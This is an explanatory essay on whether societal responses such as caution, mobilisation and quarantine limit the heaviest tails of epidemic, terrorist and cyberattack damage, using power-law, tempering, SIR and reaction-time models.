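# Whether Societal Response Limits the Worst Damage from Attacks and Epidemics

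## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Most epidemics, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks do little damage, and a handful account for most of the deaths or most of the money lost. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that are each estimated to have killed more than a thousand people. The median epidemic killed about 76,000 people, but the average toll was 4.9 million, because a few huge plagues pull the average up. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are far more likely than under a bell curve.

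Nobody has yet observed the most worrying events, such as an engineered pandemic that kills billions, so researchers often estimate how likely they are by projecting from smaller events. Some people argue that these projections are too high for the largest events because societies respond. As the damage mounts, people grow cautious, governments mobilise and impose quarantines, and eventually no people or machines are left to infect. If this argument is wrong, rare, huge events account for most of the risk, and a society that prepares mainly for ordinary attacks is prioritising the smaller risk.

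*Extinction of the human species* (2025) presents both sides of the dispute. It lists the human ability to learn about a threat and respond to it among the obstacles to extinction, because that ability would have to fall short for extinction to occur. It also warns that some potential catastrophes are too large for humans to avoid or defend against at present. Biosecurity researchers call the biological ones "global catastrophic biological risks". *For the Good of the Globe* (2024) adopts a definition of such a risk as a sudden disaster beyond the collective ability of governments and the private sector to control. The claim about societal response is, in effect, that very few events will ever fit that definition.

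### What the tail exponent does

In many of these records, the chance that an event exceeds a given size falls roughly as a power of that size: P(damage > x) ∝ x^(−α). The number α is called the tail exponent, and a smaller α makes extreme events more likely. Among events that kill more than a thousand people, the share that kill more than ten thousand is one in a hundred if α = 2, one in ten if α = 1, and nearly one in three if α = 0.5.

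The value of α determines whether larger or smaller events add more to the total damage. An event ten times larger does ten times as much harm. At α = 2 such events are also a hundred times rarer, so larger events add less to the total than smaller ones. At α = 1 they are ten times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes adds the same amount. At α = 0.5 they are only about three times rarer, so each band adds about three times as much damage as the band below it. When α is 1 or below, the average is therefore infinite unless something bounds the damage. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) stress in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that, without such a bound, the average of past events has nothing to converge to, however many events one collects.

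A calculation in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) shows how much an estimate of extinction risk can depend on the projection. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an exponent of about 0.5 from earlier work on chemical and biological terrorism and extrapolated to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. This gives (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 14 in every million attacks. Assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack of that size leads to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million. The deadliest bioterrorist incident in their count, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed five people, so the 5 billion threshold is a billion times larger than the worst case observed. They call the method naive and offer the result only as a rough order of magnitude. With an exponent of 1, the same calculation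 gives one attack in 5 billion, about 70,000 times fewer.

Cyber risk has a similar but smaller gap. A catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused, according to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on the *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. With a gap that large, α = 0.5 implies that one event in a hundred is catastrophic, and α = 1 implies one in ten thousand.

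The economist Robin Hanson treats the power law as a reference case for this reason. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), he advises worrying more about a kind of disaster if its largest events are more common than the power law implies, and less if they are rarer. He also cautions that data can establish an exponent only for the range of sizes they cover.

### Four things "response limits the tail" can mean

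The claim that response limits the tail can mean quite different things. One is truncation, a hard upper limit that no event can pass. The world's population is such a limit, but a nearly useless one. Cirillo and Taleb point out that it lies so far above any recorded death toll that bounded and unbounded tails look the same in practically any sample. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) shows mathematically that, in general, when the limit is far enough out for the amount of data, a truncated tail behaves in important respects as if it had no limit. A bound that comes from societal response is therefore useful only if it lies well below the world's population.

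It also matters how damage approaches the bound. Hanson compares two rules, starting from roughly the power law for war deaths. Under the harsher rule, the death toll D equals the disaster's severity S until S reaches the total population T, at which point everyone dies. The chance of that is about one in a thousand per year. Under the gentler rule, 1/D = 1/S + 1/T, which represents people who differ widely in their ability to survive. A disaster with a severity ten times the population then leaves 9 percent alive, and the annual chance that everyone dies drops below one in three million. The two estimates use the same data and differ only in their guess about what happens beyond it.

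Tempering is a softer limit. Beyond some size, the probability of larger events falls exponentially instead of as a power law: P(damage > x) ∝ x^(−α)·e^(−x/θ), where θ is roughly the size at which the exponential decline begins to matter. Suppose θ is a billion deaths. Compared with a pure power law, attacks that kill more than 5 billion people become about 150 times rarer, while attacks that kill more than 10 million become only 1 percent rarer. Tempering strong enough to remove most of the catastrophic risk could therefore leave no trace in the historical record. A record that shows no departure from a power law does not refute the claim, but anyone who believes in tempering at that scale needs grounds other than the record.

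Response might instead raise the tail exponent, α. The tail would keep the same form, but large events would be rarer relative to small ones at every scale. If responders halt half of the remaining events each time the damage doubles, they add exactly 1 to α. Tempering requires every additional million deaths to bring the same additional chance of a halt, so an event growing from 100 to 200 million deaths faces that chance a hundred times, while one growing from 1 to 2 million faces it once. Much of the disagreement is about whether real societies escalate their response that steeply, which is an empirical question.

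In its weakest sense, the claim is that response reduces the damage from events of every size without changing the shape of the tail. A treatment that halved the infection fatality ratio (the share of infected people who die) in every epidemic would do this. It would save half the lives otherwise lost, but if the tail is heavy, it would do little to make extreme events rarer. At α = 0.5, halving every death toll makes events above any given size only 29 percent rarer.

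The table applies each meaning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's hypothetical attack that kills 5 billion people. The effect sizes are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Effect of response | Attacks killing over 5 billion, per million attacks | Curve of frequency against size, on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0.5) | 14 | Straight line |
| Hard bound at 1 billion deaths | 0 | Nearly straight, then a sheer drop at the bound |
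| Tempering with θ = 1 billion deaths | 0.1 | Straight, then bending ever more steeply |
| Tail exponent rises to 1 | 0.0002 | Straight, but steeper throughout |
| Every death toll halved | 10 | Parallel to the original line, and lower |

The curve in the last column shows how often events of at least a given size occur. Insurers read the same curve as return times. In *Pandemic risk*'s example, a severity with a 1 percent chance per year has a return time of a hundred years.

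In principle, the shape of the curve distinguishes the meanings, but truncation and tempering are hard to tell apart in practice because both bend the curve downward among the few largest events, where data are scarcest. *Tempered Pareto-type modelling using Weibull distributions* (2020) finds such a bend in Norwegian fire insurance claims, and *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that a hard limit also makes the curve depart from a straight line. *Estimators for the exponent and upper limit, and goodness-of-fit tests* (2009) tried statistical tests for an upper limit on the masses of stars and found that most were too weak, at the typical exponent, to decide whether a limit existed. Sources also use the terms differently, and the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) uses "truncated" for a power law with an exponential cutoff, which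 is called tempering above.

Neither a larger exponent nor a uniform reduction in damage produces a bend. Detecting either requires comparing events that had a strong response with events that had a weak one, to see whether the two groups' lines differ in slope or only in height.

Societies may also make the largest events worse. Hanson observes that exponents for deaths tend to be smaller than exponents for the physical energy of the same kind of disaster, so big shocks kill out of proportion to their strength. He suspects that social collapse is the cause, because modern production depends on many specialised systems at once, and people in a severe crisis have less reason to protect their reputations by cooperating. He grants that the pattern does not prove this explanation, but it means that a societal response does not by itself imply a thinner tail.

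### Mechanisms, and which of them work the first time

Four mechanisms could limit the damage. People who see harm rising voluntarily take fewer risks. Governments and companies mobilise in an emergency, shifting money, staff and production to counter the threat. Quarantine separates infected people, or infected machines, from those they could infect. Finally, the contagion can exhaust the susceptible pool, the people or machines it can still infect.

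Exhaustion is the only one of these limits that needs no response from anybody. It limits the final size of an epidemic, which is the share of the population infected by the time it ends. Deaths equal population times final size times infection fatality ratio, so a disease that kills most of those it infects can run out of people to infect and still be a catastrophe. Caution reduces harm but fades as visible harm falls, a two-way process known as behavioural feedback. Costello, Watts and Howe (2023), in *A model of behavioural response to risk accurately predicts the statistical distribution*, model it as a kind of thermostat that returns the risk of infection to a level people will accept, until the population approaches herd immunity. This holds down the number of infections at any one time, but the total can still climb for as long as people tolerate that level of risk.

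Unlike an epidemic, a bomb does most of its damage before anyone can react, and it doesn't slow down by running out of susceptible people. The response to such an attack can mainly affect what comes after it, such as further attacks in the same campaign.

All of this concerns response within an event. Societies also learn between events by developing vaccines, changing building codes and patching software. Taleb and colleagues give the example of economies treating quarantine as an ordinary cost of doing business after the Great Plague. Such learning may well explain why some hazards have become less deadly, but it requires an earlier event. Against the first attack of its kind, only response within the event can limit the damage. General preparations such as disease surveillance speed up that response, but governments tend to let them lapse. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, a chapter in the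 Disease Control Priorities series, describes a persistent cycle of "panic and neglect" and attributes it partly to tight budgets and the difficulty of preparing for hypothetical threats.

### Speed

Whether a response during an event comes in time depends on how fast the event grows. Epidemiologists measure growth by the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. They write R0 for its value at the start, in a fully susceptible population, and R for its value at a given moment. Infections increase while R is above 1 and decline while it is below 1. A measure that lowers R from 3 to 1.2 therefore leaves the epidemic growing. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a measure mostly postpones the wave.

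Doubling time is how long it takes the number infected or compromised to double during unchecked growth. If each case causes R new ones and each round of infection takes g days, the doubling time is g·ln 2/ln R. With R = 3 and five-day rounds, cases double about every 3.2 days. Reaction time runs from the start of the event until a response slows its growth, so it includes the days or weeks before anyone notices.

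The ratio of the two matters more than either alone. Contreras and colleagues note that k missed rounds of infection multiply the cases by about R^k. With the numbers above, a reaction time of thirty days means six missed rounds and 729 times as many cases. If the disease doubled twice as fast and the reaction time stayed the same, the factor would be 729 squared, or about 530,000. A faster attack can therefore offset much of the societal response without weakening any part of it.

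On AI, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that if defenders keep mainly to workflows that run at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Much then depends on active defenders, the people or systems that detect and counter an attack while it is under way. Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, give defenders the least time to respond. The WannaCry worm of 2017 stopped after seven hours because its code happened to contain a kill switch. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, put its damage at about $1 billion, and estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and of NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could plausibly have cost around $100 billion. Recording WannaCry only as a billion-dollar event therefore hides how far luck limited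 the damage.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models can show which mechanisms would bend a tail and how quickly a response must come to do so, but their results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Researchers can test for a bend directly in historical size distributions, but only if it falls within the range of sizes already observed. Comparing places that responded differently to the same epidemic is a better test for a steeper slope or a uniform reduction, although such places usually differ in other ways too.

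Case histories are better evidence of causes because they can show whether responders stopped an outbreak or a worm, or whether it ran out of targets or happened to have a flaw that stopped it. But writers tend to pick famous successes or failures. Experiments in which AI systems attack and defend computer networks measure speeds that no historical record contains, but in settings much simpler than a real company or country. For events without any precedent, the remaining evidence comes from expert forecasts and crisis exercises, in which officials rehearse their decisions. These record what informed people expect and where plans fail, but for the largest events nobody can yet check the expectations against outcomes.

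## Epidemic models with immunity and changing behaviour

The simplest epidemic models assume that people don't change their behaviour, however many die. In these models, an epidemic slows only because it runs out of people to infect. More elaborate models assume that people become more cautious as deaths rise, and they provide the best argument for optimism about the largest epidemics.

### Running out of people

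The standard model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and assumes that recovered people stay immune. Suppose everyone mixes at random and a share s of the population is still susceptible. Someone who would have infected R0 others at the start now infects only R0·s, because the remaining contacts are with immune people. Infections begin to fall once R0·s drops below 1, which happens when the share of the population that has caught the disease passes 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold.

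Infections peak when the epidemic crosses the threshold, and the people who are ill then go on to infect others, though fewer than one each on average. The final size z is the fraction of the population infected over the whole epidemic. If z·N people out of N catch the disease and each makes R0 infectious contacts, every member of the population receives R0·z such contacts on average. If contacts fall at random, the chance of receiving none, and so escaping infection, is exp(−R0·z). Hence z = 1 − exp(−R0·z). In *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky also use this equation for epidemics that take off. It has no simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

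| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% |

A moderately contagious disease runs out of people to infect only when nearly everyone has caught it. If R0 is 3 and half of those infected die, the disease kills 47 percent of the population. This limit truncates the tail, but it is hardly more useful than the limit set by the size of the population.

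*Outbreak size distributions in epidemics with multiple stages* (Antal and Krapivsky, 2012) includes a basic model in which an outbreak that begins with one person dies out by chance with probability 1/R0, or one time in three when R0 is 3. Outbreaks that die out usually do so while they are tiny, and those that survive infect most of the population. Unchecked outbreaks of a single disease are therefore either very small or very large, with few in between. A smooth heavy tail in outbreak sizes must come from something else, such as differences between diseases and populations, or transmission that stays close to R = 1.

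Uneven susceptibility lowers the bound. Manrubia and Zanette (2022), in *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, simulated a population whose members take different amounts of risk. The biggest risk-takers tended to catch the disease first, leaving people who were harder to infect. The size of this effect depends on how widely people differ. With R0 = 3, if half the population is three times as susceptible as the other half and everyone is equally infectious once ill, the final size falls from 94 to 85 percent. If susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, so that its standard deviation equals its mean, the final size is 67 percent. That much variation would save many lives by sparing more than a quarter of the population from infection, but it isn't enough to make a catastrophic epidemic an ordinary one.

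Other complications remove the bound. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky note that the susceptible pool never runs out if people can catch the disease again as soon as they recover. If immunity wanes more slowly, or the virus evolves to escape it, people become susceptible again after a delay, and total infections can eventually exceed the population. Deaths need not rise in proportion, since a second infection may well be milder than the first.

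### Holding R below 1

A response that keeps R below 1 limits outbreaks far more tightly. Every chain of infection is then certain to die out, as the survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains, and the average chain has 1/(1 − R) cases. When R is 0.9, one infected traveller leads to ten cases on average, including the traveller.

The sizes vary widely around that average. Suppose the number of new infections caused by each case follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. For large n, the probability that the chain ends at exactly n cases is then proportional to n^(−3/2)·e^(−n/θ), where θ = 1/(R − 1 − ln R). This is a tempered power law with a tail exponent of 0.5 and a cutoff at around θ cases. Antal and Krapivsky prove that at R = 1 the power-law part is the same for any distribution of new infections per case with a finite variance, if all cases are the same type.

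| R | Average cases per introduction | Cutoff θ, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,900 |
| 1 | No finite average | No cutoff |

As R approaches 1, the cutoff grows roughly as 2/(1 − R)², so halving the distance to 1 makes the cutoff about four times larger. At R = 1, only the size of the population limits the chain. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find that the largest outbreaks from a single case then grow as N^(2/3) and the average outbreak as N^(1/3). For a world of 8 billion people, that suggests a maximum in the millions and an average in the thousands. *Epidemic plateau in critical SIR dynamics with non-trivial initial conditions* (2020) points out that the variation around the average grows much faster with population than the average itself, so the average is a poor guide to any one outbreak.

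Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the same tail exponent, 0.5, for chemical and biological terrorism. The match may be a coincidence, since their exponent describes how deadly different attacks are, not how far one infection spreads. But even a very simple contagion process can produce a tail that heavy if transmission is at the threshold.

Some real infections stay below the threshold without any emergency response. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* describes the "stuttering chains" they produce, with Nipah virus as an example. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* covers 323 cases in 67 outbreaks and estimates a median R of 0.43. With Poisson transmission, the cutoff in outbreak size would be about 4 cases. But most Nipah patients infect nobody and a few infect many, which makes large outbreaks more likely. *Epidemic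 Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* gives a formula for outbreak sizes when infectiousness is uneven. Applied to the Nipah estimates, it puts the cutoff at about 56 cases. The average chain length is the same in both cases, so R alone can make a response look safer than it is.

Fluctuations in transmission also weaken the guarantee. *Noise can lead to exponential epidemic spreading despite R0 below one* (2021) shows that when transmission varies over time, the expected size of an outbreak can grow even though a calculation based on the average predicts decline. For example, if precautions are equally likely to hold R at 0.5 or let it rise to 1.3, and either state lasts for ten rounds of infection, the average R is 0.9. The expected number of new cases per round still rises almost sevenfold, because the growth at 1.3 adds far more cases than the decline at 0.5 removes. With a constant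 R of 0.9, it would fall by about two thirds.

These cutoffs all apply to a single introduction of the disease. If 10,000 people are already infected when a response brings R down to 0.9, the outbreak behaves like 10,000 separate introductions, and about 90,000 more people will catch the disease before it dies out. The number already infected when the response takes effect depends on reaction time, which the next section covers.

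### Caution that rises and falls with deaths

Nothing so far explains why R should fall below 1. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) include a reason in their model by having people reduce transmission as the death rate rises. The model divides transmission by 1 + (δ/δc)^k, where δ is the share of the population that dies each day, δc is the daily death rate at which people have halved transmission, and k sets how sharply they react around that level.

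Early in an epidemic few people die, so behaviour barely changes and infections grow exponentially. As deaths mount, transmission falls until each infection causes just one more. If most people are still susceptible, that happens when

R0 / (1 + (δ/δc)^k) = 1, which gives δ = δc·(R0 − 1)^(1/k).

Caution then holds the epidemic near this level, as in the thermostat model of Costello and colleagues. If δc is small compared with the daily death rate among infectious people, the epidemic plateaus long before herd immunity.

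Suppose a disease with R0 = 3 spreads in a country of 100 million people, k = 1, and people halve transmission when daily deaths reach one per million, or 100 nationwide. Deaths settle at 200 a day, or about 60,000 over 300 days. If behaviour did not change, a disease that kills 1 percent of those infected would kill 940,000.

The plateau formula contains no fatality ratio. If a disease is ten times deadlier, people react when a tenth as many have caught it, and the same number die each day. The table repeats the calculation for four infection fatality ratios, allowing for the slow decline in the number of susceptible people. The table leaves out the surge before the plateau, which can be large when deaths lag well behind infections.

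| Infection fatality ratio | Deaths with no change in behaviour | Deaths in 300 days on the plateau | Share infected in those 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94,000 | 40,000 | 40% |
| 1% | 940,000 | 57,000 | 6% |
| 10% | 9.4 million | 60,000 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47 million | 60,000 | 0.1% |

Changes in behaviour prevent little more than half of the deaths that would otherwise occur in the mildest epidemic, and nearly all of them in the deadliest. If real populations behaved like this, fatality ratios would contribute almost nothing to the tail over about a year. Contagiousness would still matter, but less than one might expect. Raising R0 from 3 to 9 makes the plateau four times as high when k is 1 and twice as high when k is 2.

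A plateau doesn't end the epidemic. *Epidemics with Behavior* (Fukuda, Kos and Wolf, 2021) models people who weigh the nuisance of keeping their distance against the risk of infection at each moment. It proves that if the disease spreads at all, more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population eventually catches it. If more than 1/R0 of the population were still susceptible as infections died away, people would drop their precautions, R would rise above 1 again, and the epidemic would restart. With R0 = 3, voluntary caution can at best reduce the share ever infected from 94 to 67 percent. The minimum death toll is therefore proportional to the fatality ratio. At a ratio of 1 percent, the country in the example eventually loses at least 670,000 people, and at 50 percent it loses at least 33 million.

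The optimistic reading still holds because infections build up slowly. In the example, a population would take about nine years to get most of the way to herd immunity against a disease with 1 percent fatality, and about ninety years against one with 10 percent. The deadlier the disease, the fewer infections people tolerate and the longer the plateau lasts, so a vaccine or treatment that arrives after two years would prevent most of the deaths. The proof by Fukuda and colleagues also relies on a model in which, for mathematical convenience, infections can become extremely rare but never reach zero. In a real population, the last chain of infection can end by chance, or health workers can end it by tracing and isolating cases.

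The epidemic could also end if people respond to the total number of deaths so far as well as to the daily rate. In Weitz and colleagues' model of this, people stay cautious because the total never falls, and cases decline rapidly after the peak. But in most of the 17 US states they studied during COVID-19, people began moving around more before deaths had peaked, the opposite of what a model based only on caution predicts. The model reproduced this when they added fatigue. The epidemic then had a single peak if people had found lasting ways to make their contacts safer, such as wearing masks. If they hadn't, deaths rose towards the level of an uncontrolled epidemic, and only herd immunity stopped the rise.

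Fatigue matters even more for a disease that never goes away. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) models a population in which births keep adding susceptible people. About half of the population would remain cautious indefinitely only if caution took about 130 years to wear off. Studies find that real protective behaviour erodes within weeks or months. When caution fades that quickly, awareness still shapes the early waves but has almost no effect on how common the disease is in the long run.

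Manrubia and Zanette reach a related result with a model in which people take fewer risks as infections spread, and regain confidence each time they expose themselves and come to no harm. The epidemic goes through waves of decreasing height, and R settles around 1. This kind of voluntary caution therefore moves R towards the value at which chains of infection have no cutoff. Bringing R clearly below 1 and keeping it there requires more deliberate action.

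### Could a deadlier disease kill no more people?

In a July 2020 post on the economics site Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner made the optimistic case that, other things equal, a deadlier disease will infect fewer people because governments and individuals respond to risk. He describes society's demand for safety as "roughly unit elastic", meaning that a disease ten times as deadly would infect about a tenth as many people and so kill about the same number. He suggests that if COVID-19 had been as deadly as AIDS, Britain would have lost no more people than the roughly 45,000 it had lost by then.

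A reader of the post objected that precautions are burdensome, so we should expect people to offset only part of the extra danger. Sumner replied that small changes in behaviour can greatly change the size of an epidemic when they move R from, say, 1.1 to 0.9. The mathematics supports him. According to the final-size equation, a disease with R held at 1.1 infects about 18 percent of a population. With R at 0.9, each introduction leads to ten cases on average. A society already close to R = 1 can therefore benefit enormously from a little more effort, and a deadlier disease gives it a reason to make that effort.

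Carl Shulman, who has written about catastrophic biological risks, makes a similar argument from cost. If isolation measures already cost a country more than a tenth of its annual output, it is worth spending another tenth to stop the disease. Against a pathogen a hundred times as lethal as COVID-19, it would make sense to spend most of the world's output. Shulman thinks that, with years of warning and mobilisation like that of the Second World War, some rich countries could use existing technology to give people protection comparable to that of the highest-security laboratories. He doesn't expect them to build this protection in advance based on speculation.

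This argument is serious, and Weitz and colleagues' model shows that it is at least coherent, but it holds only if several things are true at once.

People have to see the danger while they can still avoid it. Another of Sumner's readers imagined a virus that spreads through the air like measles, causes no symptoms for a year, like HIV, and then kills everyone it infected. Nearly everybody could catch it before anyone had a reason to worry, and Sumner conceded that this was a good counterexample. The model of Fukuda and colleagues has the same weakness in a less extreme form. In it, a sufficiently harmful disease never takes off, because people avoid one another from the start. But the smaller the initial outbreak, the more harmful the disease must be to have this effect. It must be about a thousand times more harmful when one person in a million is infected than when one in a thousand is,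 because even a terrible disease gives an individual little reason to stay at home while cases are rare. Shulman's "years of warning" is a much stronger version of the requirement that people see the danger in time.

People also have to be able to cut their contacts far enough. Stopping growth means cutting transmission by two thirds if R0 is 3, and by nine tenths if it is 10. The formula of Weitz and colleagues sets no limit on how far transmission can fall, but someone has to grow food, nurse the sick and keep the water running. If a quarter of normal transmission comes from contacts that nobody can give up, caution can slow an epidemic with an R0 above 4 but cannot produce an early plateau. Sumner raises the possibility that no feasible response would have been enough in poor, densely populated countries with weak governments.

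Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that people tolerate the same number of deaths from every disease, and that this number doesn't change over time. The plateau is proportional to δc, the death rate at which people halve transmission. Weitz and colleagues simulated values from 0.5 to 50 deaths per million people per day, a range that changes the predicted death toll by up to a hundredfold. If people get used to continuing deaths, both δc and the plateau rise.

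### When caution helps little or backfires

The effect of caution also depends on what people know about who is infected. Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023), in *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, simulated a disease with R0 = 3 among people who balance their social lives against the risk of infection. People knew either only how common the disease was in the population ("global awareness") or which of their own contacts were infected ("local awareness"). Both lowered the peak by similar amounts. But when people greatly feared infection, local awareness nearly suppressed the epidemic, while global awareness reduced total infections only slightly.

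The difference arises early, because someone who knows that a friend is infected can act when the whole country has only a few cases, while someone who watches national figures has no reason to act until the disease is widespread. The simulations assume that people learn of a contact's infection immediately, and Nemati Fard and colleagues expect that delays would weaken the local response much more than the global one. Local awareness would help little against a disease that spreads before symptoms appear, unless people learned of infected contacts through fast testing and contact tracing. The plateau model relies on national death figures, so it is closer to the less effective global response.

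Avoiding infected people can enlarge an epidemic if those who avoid them seek out new contacts instead. Leung, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *Individual preventive measures during an epidemic may have negative population-level outcomes*, simulated people who break off contact with anyone they discover to be infectious and, nine times out of ten, replace that contact with someone chosen at random. Switching always lowers the risk for the person who does it, but in some networks it raises the total number of infections, because the new contacts link previously isolated people to the rest of the population. In one network of three-person groups with few outside links, switching made a large outbreak possible where none could have occurred before. Leung and colleagues also found more infections in total in a real network of scientific co-authors, but little average effect from modest distancing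 in a network of Facebook friends.

This result applies to partial measures, such as closing schools while children meet elsewhere, and has little bearing on a frightened population that stays at home. Dropping contacts without replacing them always helps, and sufficiently rapid distancing helps even when people replace most of the contacts they drop. *Epidemic paradox induced by awareness driven network dynamics* (2024) also finds that more awareness can produce larger epidemics, in networks where a few people have very many contacts and infection gives no lasting immunity.

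When a measure makes each contact safer, people may respond by meeting more often, as drivers may go faster once they wear seat belts. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha, 2022) works out when this reaction outweighs the direct benefit. Its equations imply that this happens when fear of infection has already made people cut their activity to less than half its normal level. A meeting takes two people, so at half activity there are a quarter as many meetings. Stopping an epidemic's growth requires a cut that large only if R0 is about 4 or more. This fits the paper's calibration, in which the reaction outweighs the benefit with an R0 of 7 but not with 2.5.

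Under the same conditions, making the disease less harmful increases the total harm from new infections, because people relax so much. Conversely, a deadlier disease would do less total harm at that moment, which goes further than Sumner's claim. But the effect may be temporary. Fukuda and colleagues find that lower transmissibility can raise the peak of an epidemic but always reduces the total number of infections once the disease has taken off.

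Espinoza, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment*, modelled a health emergency that officials declare once infections reach a set level. News of the danger then spreads from person to person, and those who hear it take precautions for a limited time, ten days on average in the main simulations. The most surprising result is that very early detection led to a large epidemic, because people took precautions while almost everyone was still susceptible and the disease returned after they relaxed. Very late detection also led to a larger epidemic than detection at some point in between.

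This result depends on people taking precautions only once. If they can take them again when cases return, or if the early response eliminates the disease, acting early need not waste those precautions. The model also included a quarantine for a fraction of new cases. When Espinoza and colleagues removed the voluntary precautions and kept the quarantine, the reversal disappeared, and later detection led to a larger epidemic.

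## Models of how reaction time shapes the largest losses

Bringing R below 1 stops an epidemic from growing, but by then it may already be enormous. If damage starts at D0 and doubles every Td days, then after a reaction time of T days it has reached

D = D0·2^(T/Td).

The response time T divided by the doubling time Td is the number of doublings before the response. Ten doublings multiply the damage by about a thousand, whether they take a month or a minute. A slow epidemic can therefore grow by a larger factor than a fast computer worm if it doubles more times before the response.

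Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments intervened. The effect of an intervention typically took at least nine days to appear in the figures, during which cases could grow eightfold. Most early publications had overestimated the doubling time, putting it at five to seven days. Over a month, cases that double every six days grow 32-fold, while cases that double every three days grow about a thousandfold. The doubling time can't be calculated from R0 alone, because it also depends on how soon infected people infect others. Pellis and colleagues show that an R0 of 2.2 is compatible with a doubling time of 7.4 days or with one less than half as long.

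The formula gives the damage done by the time the response takes effect, but the final toll is higher. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a model to several national outbreaks. Reported active cases in Italy peaked at eight times their level when the lockdown was decided, and those in France peaked at ten times. They kept rising after the decision because test reports lagged behind infections and patients took weeks to recover.

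### When reaction time varies by chance

Reaction times differ from one event to the next. In the simplest model, an event that is still growing has the same chance of being stopped each day, however long it has been running. Reaction time then follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the chance that it exceeds t days is e^(−t/μ). Damage grows as D0·e^(rt), where r = ln 2/Td, so it exceeds x only if the reaction takes longer than ln(x/D0)/r days. Substituting this for t gives

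P(D > x) = (x/D0)^(−1/(rμ)),

which is a power law with α = 1/(rμ). Reed and Hughes (2002), in *From gene families and genera to incomes and internet file sizes*, propose this mechanism as a general reason why power laws are so common. Long delays are exponentially rare, but they do exponentially more damage, and the two effects combine into a power law.

With a three-day doubling time and a mean reaction time of seven days, α is about 0.62, and 1.4 percent of events grow at least a thousandfold. Reducing the mean reaction time to three days raises α to about 1.44 and makes such growth about 300 times rarer, at 0.005 percent of events. If nothing bounds the damage, its average is infinite once the mean reaction time reaches 1.44 doubling times, or 4.3 days in this example.

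In this model, a faster response raises the tail exponent but leaves the tail heavy. With a mean reaction time of three days, 37 percent of the events still growing double again, whether they have reached a hundred cases or a million. Only a guaranteed maximum reaction time or exhaustion of the susceptible pool truncates the tail. If no response ever takes longer than 14 days, damage can grow at most 25-fold. Exhaustion happens late, since an outbreak that starts with one case needs about 80 days of unchecked growth to reach 100 million people. With a mean reaction time of seven days, only about one outbreak in 90,000 lasts that long, so this limit leaves most of the tail intact.

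*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the converse, that if death tolls follow a power law, then total growth (the growth rate multiplied by the time) follows an exponential distribution. A small error in estimating growth can therefore become a very large error in estimating deaths. But total growth can vary because reaction times vary or because some diseases spread faster than others, so a power law in the historical record doesn't show that slow responses caused it.

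### Evidence for the mechanism

*On the emergence of a power law in the distribution of COVID-19* (Beare and Toda, 2020) used data from US counties to test a model that combines exponential growth with varying durations. By 31 March 2020, 2,121 counties had reported at least one case. Cases grew by about 18 percent a day on average, and a county's growth rate did not depend on how many cases it already had. The time since the first case varied between counties, and its distribution had an exponential tail. Beare and Toda predicted a tail exponent of 0.936 for cases per county from the growth rates and durations alone. Their direct estimate was 0.930, with a standard error of 0.081.

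This is good evidence for the arithmetic but little evidence about response. The durations ended because the researchers took a snapshot on 31 March, when precautions had barely begun to slow the epidemic, so the result doesn't show whether real reaction times have an exponential tail.

*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* applies the idea to attacks that governments try to stop. In its "toy model", the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plot survives falls exponentially, because the state may arrest the plotters or they may give up. If the state has a slight advantage, the tail exponent is slightly above 1, which roughly matches much of the paper's data. In this model, the response prevents attacks instead of limiting their size. However, *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist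 attacks* (2009) derives a power law from terrorist cells that merge and break apart, so a power law alone does not show that policing caused it.

### Other patterns of delay

The power law still holds under some changes to the assumptions. Reed and Hughes show that growth can fluctuate at random, and *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) allows growth rates to depend on earlier ones. Beare and Toda point out that only the tail of the distribution of response times has to be exponential. If growth fluctuated but every response took the same time, damage would instead be log-normal, meaning that its logarithm would follow a bell curve. The tail of a log-normal distribution eventually falls faster than any power law.

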